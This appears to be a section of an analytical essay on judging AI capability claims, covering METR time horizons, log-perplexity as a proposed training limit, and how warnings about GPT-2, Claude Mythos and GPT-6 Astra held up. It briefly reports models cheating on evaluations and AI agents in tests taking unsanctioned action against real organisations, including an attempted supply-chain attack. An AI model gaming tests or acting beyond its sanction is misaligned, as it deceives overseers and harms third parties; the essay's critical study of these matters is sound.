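Sol also shows that passing a test doesn't always prove a model has the ability testers wanted to measure. A model can pass by cheating, or because the questions and answers were in its training data. Memorised answers are weak evidence of how the model would handle a new problem. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping questions private, or by checking whether the model does much worse on questions written after its training ended.

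Test tasks are also usually tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Automatic scoring can also pass work that people would reject. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, for poor code quality or broken conventions.

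Developers' own records now provide better evidence of this gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That would put their 50% time horizon on this work at roughly three hours or less, far below the lowest of METR's three estimates for Sol. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

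Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that benchmarks and forecasts based on them badly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He is right that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks should not be treated as a measure of real research. But OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, so the real-world figures are also rising quickly. Some failures may also have occurred because the model lacked information that a human colleague would have known, not because it lacked skill.

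METR has tried to narrow the gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

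### Which error is likelier

When a developer claims that a model can't do something, readers should look first for signs that the test was weak, such as a single attempt at each task, missing tools, safeguards left on, or failures caused by refusals or badly formatted answers. If the report doesn't cover these details, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. If another team got a much higher score from the same model, as METR did with Sonnet 3.6, the developer has almost certainly understated its ability. A score close to the maximum probably understates ability too, because the test has no harder tasks to separate a good model from an excellent one.

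To judge a developer's claim that a model can do something, it helps to know whether the model had seen the answers, whether anyone checked its successes for cheating, and whether a person would have accepted the work. If a model scores much higher on old public questions than on new private ones, that suggests it memorised answers. A high score on short, computer-marked tasks is likely to overstate how well the model would handle a long project with unclear goals.

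A single report can also err in both directions. For example, it may understate how well the model can answer biology questions, because the testers asked each one only once, and overstate how much its answers would help a beginner in a laboratory.

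## Whether results on today's models predict the next ones

Anyone who uses today's test results to argue for a law about later models is also making a forecast. Some forecasters extend the trend in the length of tasks models can complete. Others extend the trend in how well models predict text, then guess which abilities will follow.

### Choosing a doubling time

METR's researchers proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). On their tests it has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so forecasters can describe it with a simple formula:

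*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *H*₀ is the horizon today, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. Suppose the best model today has a horizon of 16 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 52 hours | About 172 hours |
| 4 months | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 89 days | About 275 hours | About 4,700 hours |

The forecasts for one year ahead range from just over one 40-hour week of work to about seven. Those for two years ahead range from about a month of full-time work to more than two years.

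All three doubling times have some support in METR's data. METR originally estimated seven months. In January 2026 it re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of tasks and got 89 days for the period since 2024 (METR, 2026). Four months is close to the latest figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's update of 20 November 2026 put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

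The right choice depends on which years the future will resemble. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning would soon take up a sizable share of developers' computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold by moving computers from other work, but one that already uses 50% can at most double it that way.

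That slowdown had not shown up by November. A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the same pace as before.

Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR found that progress at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Suppose the doubling time starts at four months, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the horizon would be about 169 hours, instead of 128 with a constant doubling time, a difference too small to detect with current tests. After two years, it would be about 6,700 hours instead of 1,024.

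In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from this sensitivity that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast forecast allows, or if it fails when the crucial events don't happen in 2027. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a single date.

### METR's November update

A forecast also has to start from what current models can do, and METR is finding that harder to measure. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, Kinniment and colleagues found in their November update that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

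Newsroom America reports that the models did worse on tasks that require judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they fell short of people. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

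The trend on software tasks may predict some dangers better than others. Whether a hack succeeded is fairly easy to check, so developers can train models to hack in much the same way as they train them to code. Growing a virus, however, takes weeks and can fail for reasons that nobody identifies. Forecasters need a separate argument for applying the doubling time from software tasks to biology.

Measurement is getting harder partly because METR keeps running out of difficult tasks. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Lee pointed out in April that the best models failed too few tasks for anyone to tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. Longer tasks help, but METR needs to know how long they take people, so someone may have to spend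 a week completing a single task.

METR can't run every old model on the new tasks. In January it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, in part because developers had withdrawn some of the others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with METR's chart, covers public models but omits some because METR has limited capacity. If a company's best internal model is four months ahead of its public one, a forecaster who starts from the chart may use a horizon half as long as it should be.

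### Errors that matter and errors that don't

An error in the starting point distorts a forecast less than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how METR estimates how long each task takes humans. METR averages the times of successful human attempts and treats the result as exact, even when few people tried. If those times are systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

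An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it shifts a forecast by roughly five months, no matter how far ahead the forecast extends. An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast more the further ahead it extends.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If so, they would finish faster, so those tasks would look shorter than they are and METR would understate recent progress. Witkin complains more broadly that METR timed very few people and drew them from its own circle. METR could help settle both points by publishing more data about them.

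Not every doubling is equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

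This could make the growth before 2025 look more impressive than it was. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and over most of that range, longer tasks were only slightly harder. Extra length added more difficulty between 40 minutes and 12 hours, the range of the later increase.

Naam thinks forecasters should use companies' records of real work instead of extending benchmark trends. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google, and of about 16 minutes at OpenAI after he adjusts for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

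A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, it would stay 20 months behind. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. He may be right, but four months is a short period, and staff may give models harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. Companies' records are better evidence than benchmarks of what models do at work today, but they still cover too little time to replace the benchmark trend.

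### Log-perplexity

The alternative to task length is log-perplexity, a measure from the model's training. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later teach it to follow instructions or use tools. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the mean of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

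Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the errors are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. They total about 4.6, and dividing by the four tokens gives a log-perplexity of about 1.15. A model that gave every token a probability of 100% would score 0.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the scores of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test text is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column of the table below is *e* raised to minus the score. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this is a kind of average of the probabilities that the model gave to the right token.

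| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | More new abilities, which he cannot name |

The change in mathematics was abrupt. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. After upgrading to a model with a score of about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another.

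A developer can forecast the score of a planned training run quite well, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Forecasting the best score on a given date is harder, because researchers may find better methods in the meantime. OpenAI's curve steepened sharply in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a great many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would make the old trend a poor guide.

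### From a score to an ability

Even if developers could perfectly predict a model's score, they would not know what the model could do. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that certain abilities would appear at certain scores. He adds that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to appear.

Abilities can appear suddenly partly because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a task of 100 independent steps about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, the completion rate rises to about 37%. A small, steady improvement can therefore turn an almost useless hacking tool into a dangerous one. To predict when this will happen, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the attack takes and how often the model fails at each, and can't get either number from log-perplexity.

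The score is also an average, so it can improve while something important gets worse. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model doesn't always have the better perplexity. For example, two models might answer ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gives the right answer a probability of 55% every time, so it gets all ten right and has a log-perplexity of 0.60. The second gives the right answer 95% on nine questions and 30% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its log-perplexity is 0.17, and lower is better.

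An earlier attempt to derive abilities from prediction error would have badly misled anyone who used it to predict when AI would contribute to science. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a method that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed in 2023, which uses the error to estimate how long a model could write before a judge realised that the author wasn't human. On this basis, Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to produce human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics for far less. Liu's calculation may still be correct, because solving a problem is not the same as writing a paper that passes for human work.

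The method also requires knowing the lowest error any model could achieve. Nobody knows this minimum, which is above zero because some text is unpredictable to any reader. An improvement from 0.70 to 0.69 on OpenAI's test removes a tenth of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but half of it if the lowest is 0.68. Pachocki lists this unknown minimum among the weaknesses of his measure and expects small improvements in score to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach it.

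The worst problem for forecasting is the training that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's log-perplexity scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. By Lee's figures, METR's time horizon rose over the same period from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, or 90-fold. Mowshowitz says log-perplexity is "missing at least half the picture", but this understates the gap for those years. The measure missed nearly all of that progress because it came from reasoning models and other later training.

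### Common limits on training

Pachocki nevertheless wants the industry to use the measure, together with others, to set what he calls common limits. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would have to define that condition concretely, for example as having developed a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Once they met it, they could proceed to the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

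A limit on log-perplexity could let a company stop training before a dangerous model exists, because the company can estimate the score beforehand and check it during the run. A threshold for a dangerous ability is less useful for this, since companies usually discover abilities after training. However, nobody knows which log-perplexity score is dangerous. A limit at 0.70 would be a precaution against abilities that nobody has identified, and companies would have to accept the restriction on that basis.

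Companies would first need a fair way to compare scores. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their scores (error per token) are 200/250 = 0.80 and 200/320 = 0.625. The second model would be past Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 and the first well short of it, although they predict equally well.

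This is easy to correct by dividing the error by the passage's length. If the passage has 1,000 characters, both models have an error of 0.2 per character. OpenAI's staff quickly replied that such an adjustment wasn't hard and that they had not made a specific proposal. Manheim accepts that the wording allows for an adjustment, but thinks a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave others to explain why its rule needs one to be fair.

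Other differences are harder to remove. A model trained on a lot of code will do better on OpenAI's code than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. The companies could agree on a new test text, but each would have to keep it, and anything very similar, out of its training data.

OpenAI's scores may not be comparable with one another. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve doesn't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little test data. If Ord is right, the apparent acceleration in 2026 is much weaker evidence about the models of 2027. OpenAI could test this by scoring the same models on a second, larger text.

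Zach Stein-Perlman commented on Manheim's post that a company could easily stay under a limit by making its score worse while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Manheim replied that most other measures are easier to game, though he agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score would be simple. Both think a limit on pretraining alone is inadequate, and developments between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 support that view.

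Mowshowitz still wants every developer to publish its scores, even if outsiders can't yet compare them between companies. The trend in scores across one company's family of models would be informative, and publishing it would burden a company less than accepting a limit. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's list of the measure's defects, which includes most of the defects above, so he and his critics disagree less about the facts than about whether the measure is good enough to start using.

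### Forecasts that outsiders could grade

Forecasters can predict the general level of AI models a year ahead fairly well. The score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. That gives doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to the figure from METR's update. They agree partly because analysts derived the rule from models that METR had tested, but these estimates are still closer together than the range from 89 days to 7 months.

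Nobody has shown that they can predict which dangerous ability will appear, or when. A general index averages many skills that improve unevenly. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded more than twice as often at monitoring training runs as at launching them, and no one could have worked out either rate from the average alone. Not knowing the rate would matter much more if the skill were designing a pathogen.

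Companies could make their forecasts much more useful by publishing them in a form that outsiders can grade. Before training starts, a company would have to name the test, the tools and the number of attempts, and give the probability that the score will fall within a stated range. It would also have to list specific dangerous abilities, say what result would count as having each one, and give the probability that the model will have it. It would have to promise to publish the results whether or not it released the model, because otherwise it could hide a wrong forecast by shelving the model.

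The forecast should depend on the size of the training run as well as the date. Anthropic has just postponed its next model's main training to January, so a forecast for December could fail because of the delay rather than a poor understanding of AI. If the test is too dangerous to publish, the company could leave a sealed copy with an outside body.

Outsiders could then grade the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a company gives ten abilities an 80% chance each. If eight appear, it scores 0.16 and has shown some foresight. If only five appear, it scores 0.34, which is worse than if it had said 50% for each.

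Companies already make forecasts that might serve this purpose. METR saw Anthropic's projections for the metrics of future models while assessing the company, according to uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, but those projections aren't public. Pachocki's forecast is public, and outsiders will be able to check whether OpenAI's models reach 0.70. But he didn't name the abilities he expects at that level, so almost anything new that those models do could count as a success.

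## Whether past warnings held up after outsiders got access

Few developers have made forecasts precise enough for a Brier score, but readers can still grade an old warning as a rough prediction. To do this, they need to know what the company claimed and on what evidence, who else got access to the model and when, what those people found, and what is still unknown.

In most warnings, a developer says that its model has some ability and predicts serious harm if other people get access to the model. Outsiders can test for the ability as soon as they have the model. The harm also depends on attackers, defenders and safeguards, so a developer can be right about the ability but wrong about the harm.

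### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing paragraphs of text, but withheld the full version. According to Synced (2019), the company did so because it feared people would misuse the model, for example to generate fake news.

OpenAI then released increasingly large versions over nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that this "staged release" gave researchers time between versions to study the risks and benefits. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in February and had released one with 774 million by August. It said that malicious use of the 774-million version could still change its plans for the largest, which had about 1.5 billion. It released the largest in November.

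By then OpenAI had concluded that people found GPT-2's writing convincing, that users could retrain it for misuse, and that its output was hard to detect. But it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had noticed some talk of using the model for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done it.

OpenAI was therefore right about the ability, but the harm it feared did not visibly follow. Its search for misuse can't have been very reliable, because it had just found that GPT-2's text was hard to detect, and propagandists using the model had no reason to reveal it. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know of every threat and that determined groups could build a similar model. Still, the public had a half-size version for the last few months before the full release, and if that did no noticeable damage, the full version was unlikely to do much.

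Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had also released a similar model in stages. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the field needed examples of how to handle riskier research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Etzioni looks right to have questioned the fanfare, but the public lost little by waiting nine months for the full model.

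GPT-2 is a weak precedent for doubting today's warnings, though skeptics often cite it. OpenAI was guessing how propagandists would use a new kind of tool, and it did not publish a framework with capability thresholds until December 2023. The 2026 warnings about hacking are based on tests in which models broke into software.

### Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days (previously undiscovered flaws) in every major operating system and web browser if a user asked it to. The company published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

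Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's main worry was that Mythos could turn software flaws into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as a step change from earlier models and one of the primary reasons for not releasing Mythos generally.

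When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write working attacks for flaws in the Firefox browser, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took full control of ten fully updated programs, and Opus 4.6 took control of none. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

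Running Mythos a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker would therefore have to budget for all thousand runs, which a criminal gang could still afford.

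Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because software makers had repaired less than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the rest. It offered two partial substitutes.

One was a set of hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from documents. Anyone with a document can calculate its hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash or write a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic publishes a document, readers can therefore confirm that the company already had that exact text in April. Anthropic promised to publish within 135 days of reporting each flaw, which meant by 20 August for anything it reported on the day of the announcement. A hash stops a company from claiming a flaw that someone else discovered later, but it can't show how much people helped the model.

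Anthropic also paid security contractors to review 198 of Mythos's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Based on this, Carlini and colleagues suggested that Mythos had found over a thousand more critical flaws, if the remaining reports were equally good. That assumption is questionable, because Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws it considered most severe, not a random sample.

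Heidy Khlaaf's complaint about the missing false-positive rate has a partial answer. Most of the flaws were memory errors, which a standard tool can automatically confirm are real. Anthropic had not yet seen a false positive in its work on FFmpeg, a widely used video program. But the tool doesn't show whether a real error would be useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues admit that a 16-year-old flaw they showcased in FFmpeg would be hard to turn into a working attack.

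### What outsiders found

A program's maintainers are good judges of a bug report, since accepting one only makes work for them. OpenBSD has repaired the 27-year-old flaw, and FFmpeg's maintainers fixed three flaws in version 8.1. Anyone can inspect these repairs, but readers have to take Anthropic's word that Mythos found the flaws unaided. The Glasswing partners could try the model on their own software, but Anthropic chose them, and a company that has just learned of flaws in its products has good reason to keep quiet until it has fixed them.

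The most useful outside test came within two weeks from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI tested the model on a simulated company network. A full attack took 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the network, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

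With only ten runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is a better comparison because it also counts progress in failed runs. Mythos averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so it would probably have done better with a higher limit.

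AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access to them. It couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones, because its test network had no defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involved industrial equipment. Its advantage over its rivals was in sustaining long attacks. On some short, isolated exercises it was only about level with them, as UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out.

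In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Taken alone, the rise from three successes to six on the 32-step attack could easily be luck. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

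By early May, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be at a similar level to the original version of Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Mythos were both well above AISI's earlier trend. Help Net Security reported that AISI didn't know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress.

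These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a large step forward and its expectation that others would soon have similar models. They also show that withholding Mythos gave defenders only a short head start. In the summer, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. With that lag, a downloadable model would match Mythos Preview at hacking between August and November 2026, though it may take longer because Mythos was ahead of the trend.

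AISI's scores also warrant some caution. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may have involved shortcuts that would not work on a real network.

### Could smaller models do the same?

The best-known challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, an AI security company with its own approach to promote. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described giving the flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download. The models produced much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that the security expertise built into the surrounding software matters more than the model.

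But Fort had shown the small models the relevant code, while Mythos had to find it among all the other code. According to a commenter on the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, the small models reported a flaw in all 18 cases that had one, but also in 12 of 18 cases that did not.

A false-alarm rate that high would make a model almost useless for searching a large program. Suppose only one of a program's 1,000 functions has a flaw. A model that flags that function and two-thirds of the sound ones will raise 667 alarms, 666 of them false. A person or other software then has to sort through them.

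AISLE responded by building a system that searches whole programs without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reported that the system repeatedly detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, even with very small models. This was still easier than the original discovery, because AISLE knew the flaw was there and could tell when its system had succeeded. Finding new flaws is better evidence, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some that AISLE had found. AISLE also discovered six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

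AISLE has shown that Mythos was less exceptional at finding flaws than Anthropic's announcement suggested. It has not shown the same for turning flaws into attacks, which worried Anthropic most. The Decoder notes that AISLE's report and another replication both left open the possibility that Mythos was better at this, though both predicted that the gap would close.

If cheap models that anyone can download also find serious flaws, as AISLE's results suggest, then withholding Mythos protected people less than Anthropic hoped, and software makers have even more reason to hurry with repairs. The results therefore don't make the danger smaller, though sceptics sometimes cite them as if they did.

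### After the release of Fable 5

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with added guardrails for general customers. The release should have been a good test of the April warning, because criminals, researchers and ordinary companies would all have had access. But the US government intervened before the end of the month. Axios reported on 30 June that the government had shut off access to Mythos 5, then let Anthropic offer it again to a limited group of approved organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating over Fable 5. The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview.

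The government's intervention shows that officials took the danger seriously. It independently confirms the danger only if they had their own evidence, and they may have relied on the companies' findings. The intervention also interrupted the outside access that could have tested the warnings. After the government lifted its controls, outsiders could use Fable 5, which had safeguards, so a lack of attacks with it would not show that Mythos was harmless without safeguards.

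More telling evidence came by accident, when AI agents that AISI was evaluating in a routine test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The best-documented break-ins of 2026, at Hugging Face and at the three companies that Claude models hacked, also began in tests, not with criminals. Carlini and colleagues had mostly warned about what people could do with Mythos. Anthropic seems to have been right about the ability but to have said too little in that warning about a model misusing it unprompted.

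### Warnings about biological weapons

In July 2025 OpenAI treated a product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology for the first time. High is its level for meaningful help to novices. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution and still describes it as one. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 14 months later, says that future laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

For that judgement, OpenAI relied mainly on four question-and-answer tests of laboratory skills, along with earlier laboratory studies and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. Astra passed three of the four tests. On one of them it scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, because it refused many questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but it gives an upper limit on what the model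 knows, not a measurement. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests have become too easy to be informative.

Astra fell short of OpenAI's thresholds on all four tests for the Critical level. OpenAI chose these thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says setting them was difficult. A different panel might have chosen different thresholds.

Outsiders have confirmed that the models know a lot of biology. SecureBio tested Astra before its release, and Astra scored 57.8% on virology troubleshooting, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. But Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on another knowledge test and worse on a third (61.6% against 67.6%). None of these tests measures whether a person could use the model to make a weapon.

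Anthropic's judgements in 2026 have the same weakness. In February the company said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes. That statement may have been honest and accurate, but no outcome could prove it wrong, because it describes Anthropic's uncertainty rather than predicting what would happen.

Laboratory trials are the best way to check such warnings. Hong and colleagues' trial, which used models from about the time of OpenAI's first High label, found no clear benefit for novices. This is mild evidence against that warning.

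Waiting to see whether anyone attacks is even less informative, because biological attacks are so rare. Suppose that without AI there would be one serious attack every ten years on average, and that AI doubles the rate. The chance of no attack from July 2025 to the end of November 2026, about 1.4 years, is about 87% at the old rate (*e*^−0.14) and 76% at the doubled rate (*e*^−0.28). Because these chances are so close, seeing no attack is little evidence about whether AI has doubled the rate. It would be better evidence against a tenfold increase, which would lower the chance of no attack to 25%.

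Failed attempts would be more common than successful attacks, but outsiders rarely learn about them. The police may keep an investigation secret, and a company may notice a suspicious conversation without knowing whether the user was a terrorist, a student or a novelist. Anthropic accidentally removed its bioweapon filters from 133 million conversations with contractors, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because the contractors were presumably not trying to make weapons.

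### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's warning about Astra is easier to assess because the company made a firmer claim 25 days later. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model. It based this on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and gave no scores. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

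In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold in this field. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Hardened" means specially protected against attack.

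OpenAI gave much more evidence this time. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different known flaw instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws.

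OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. It broke through the official version after another 12 hours. It broke through the operating system's protections in less than 12 hours.

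Irregular, an outside company, tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, but seven is too few to show that it could never solve challenges that hard.

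Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's classification, which depends on hardened targets. Effort may partly explain the difference, because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents and work for more than a day. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". But OpenAI described success against only one browser and one operating system in its expert-led tests, and its definition requires "many". OpenAI's case that Astra meets the full threshold is weaker than its strong case that Astra is far better at hacking than earlier models.

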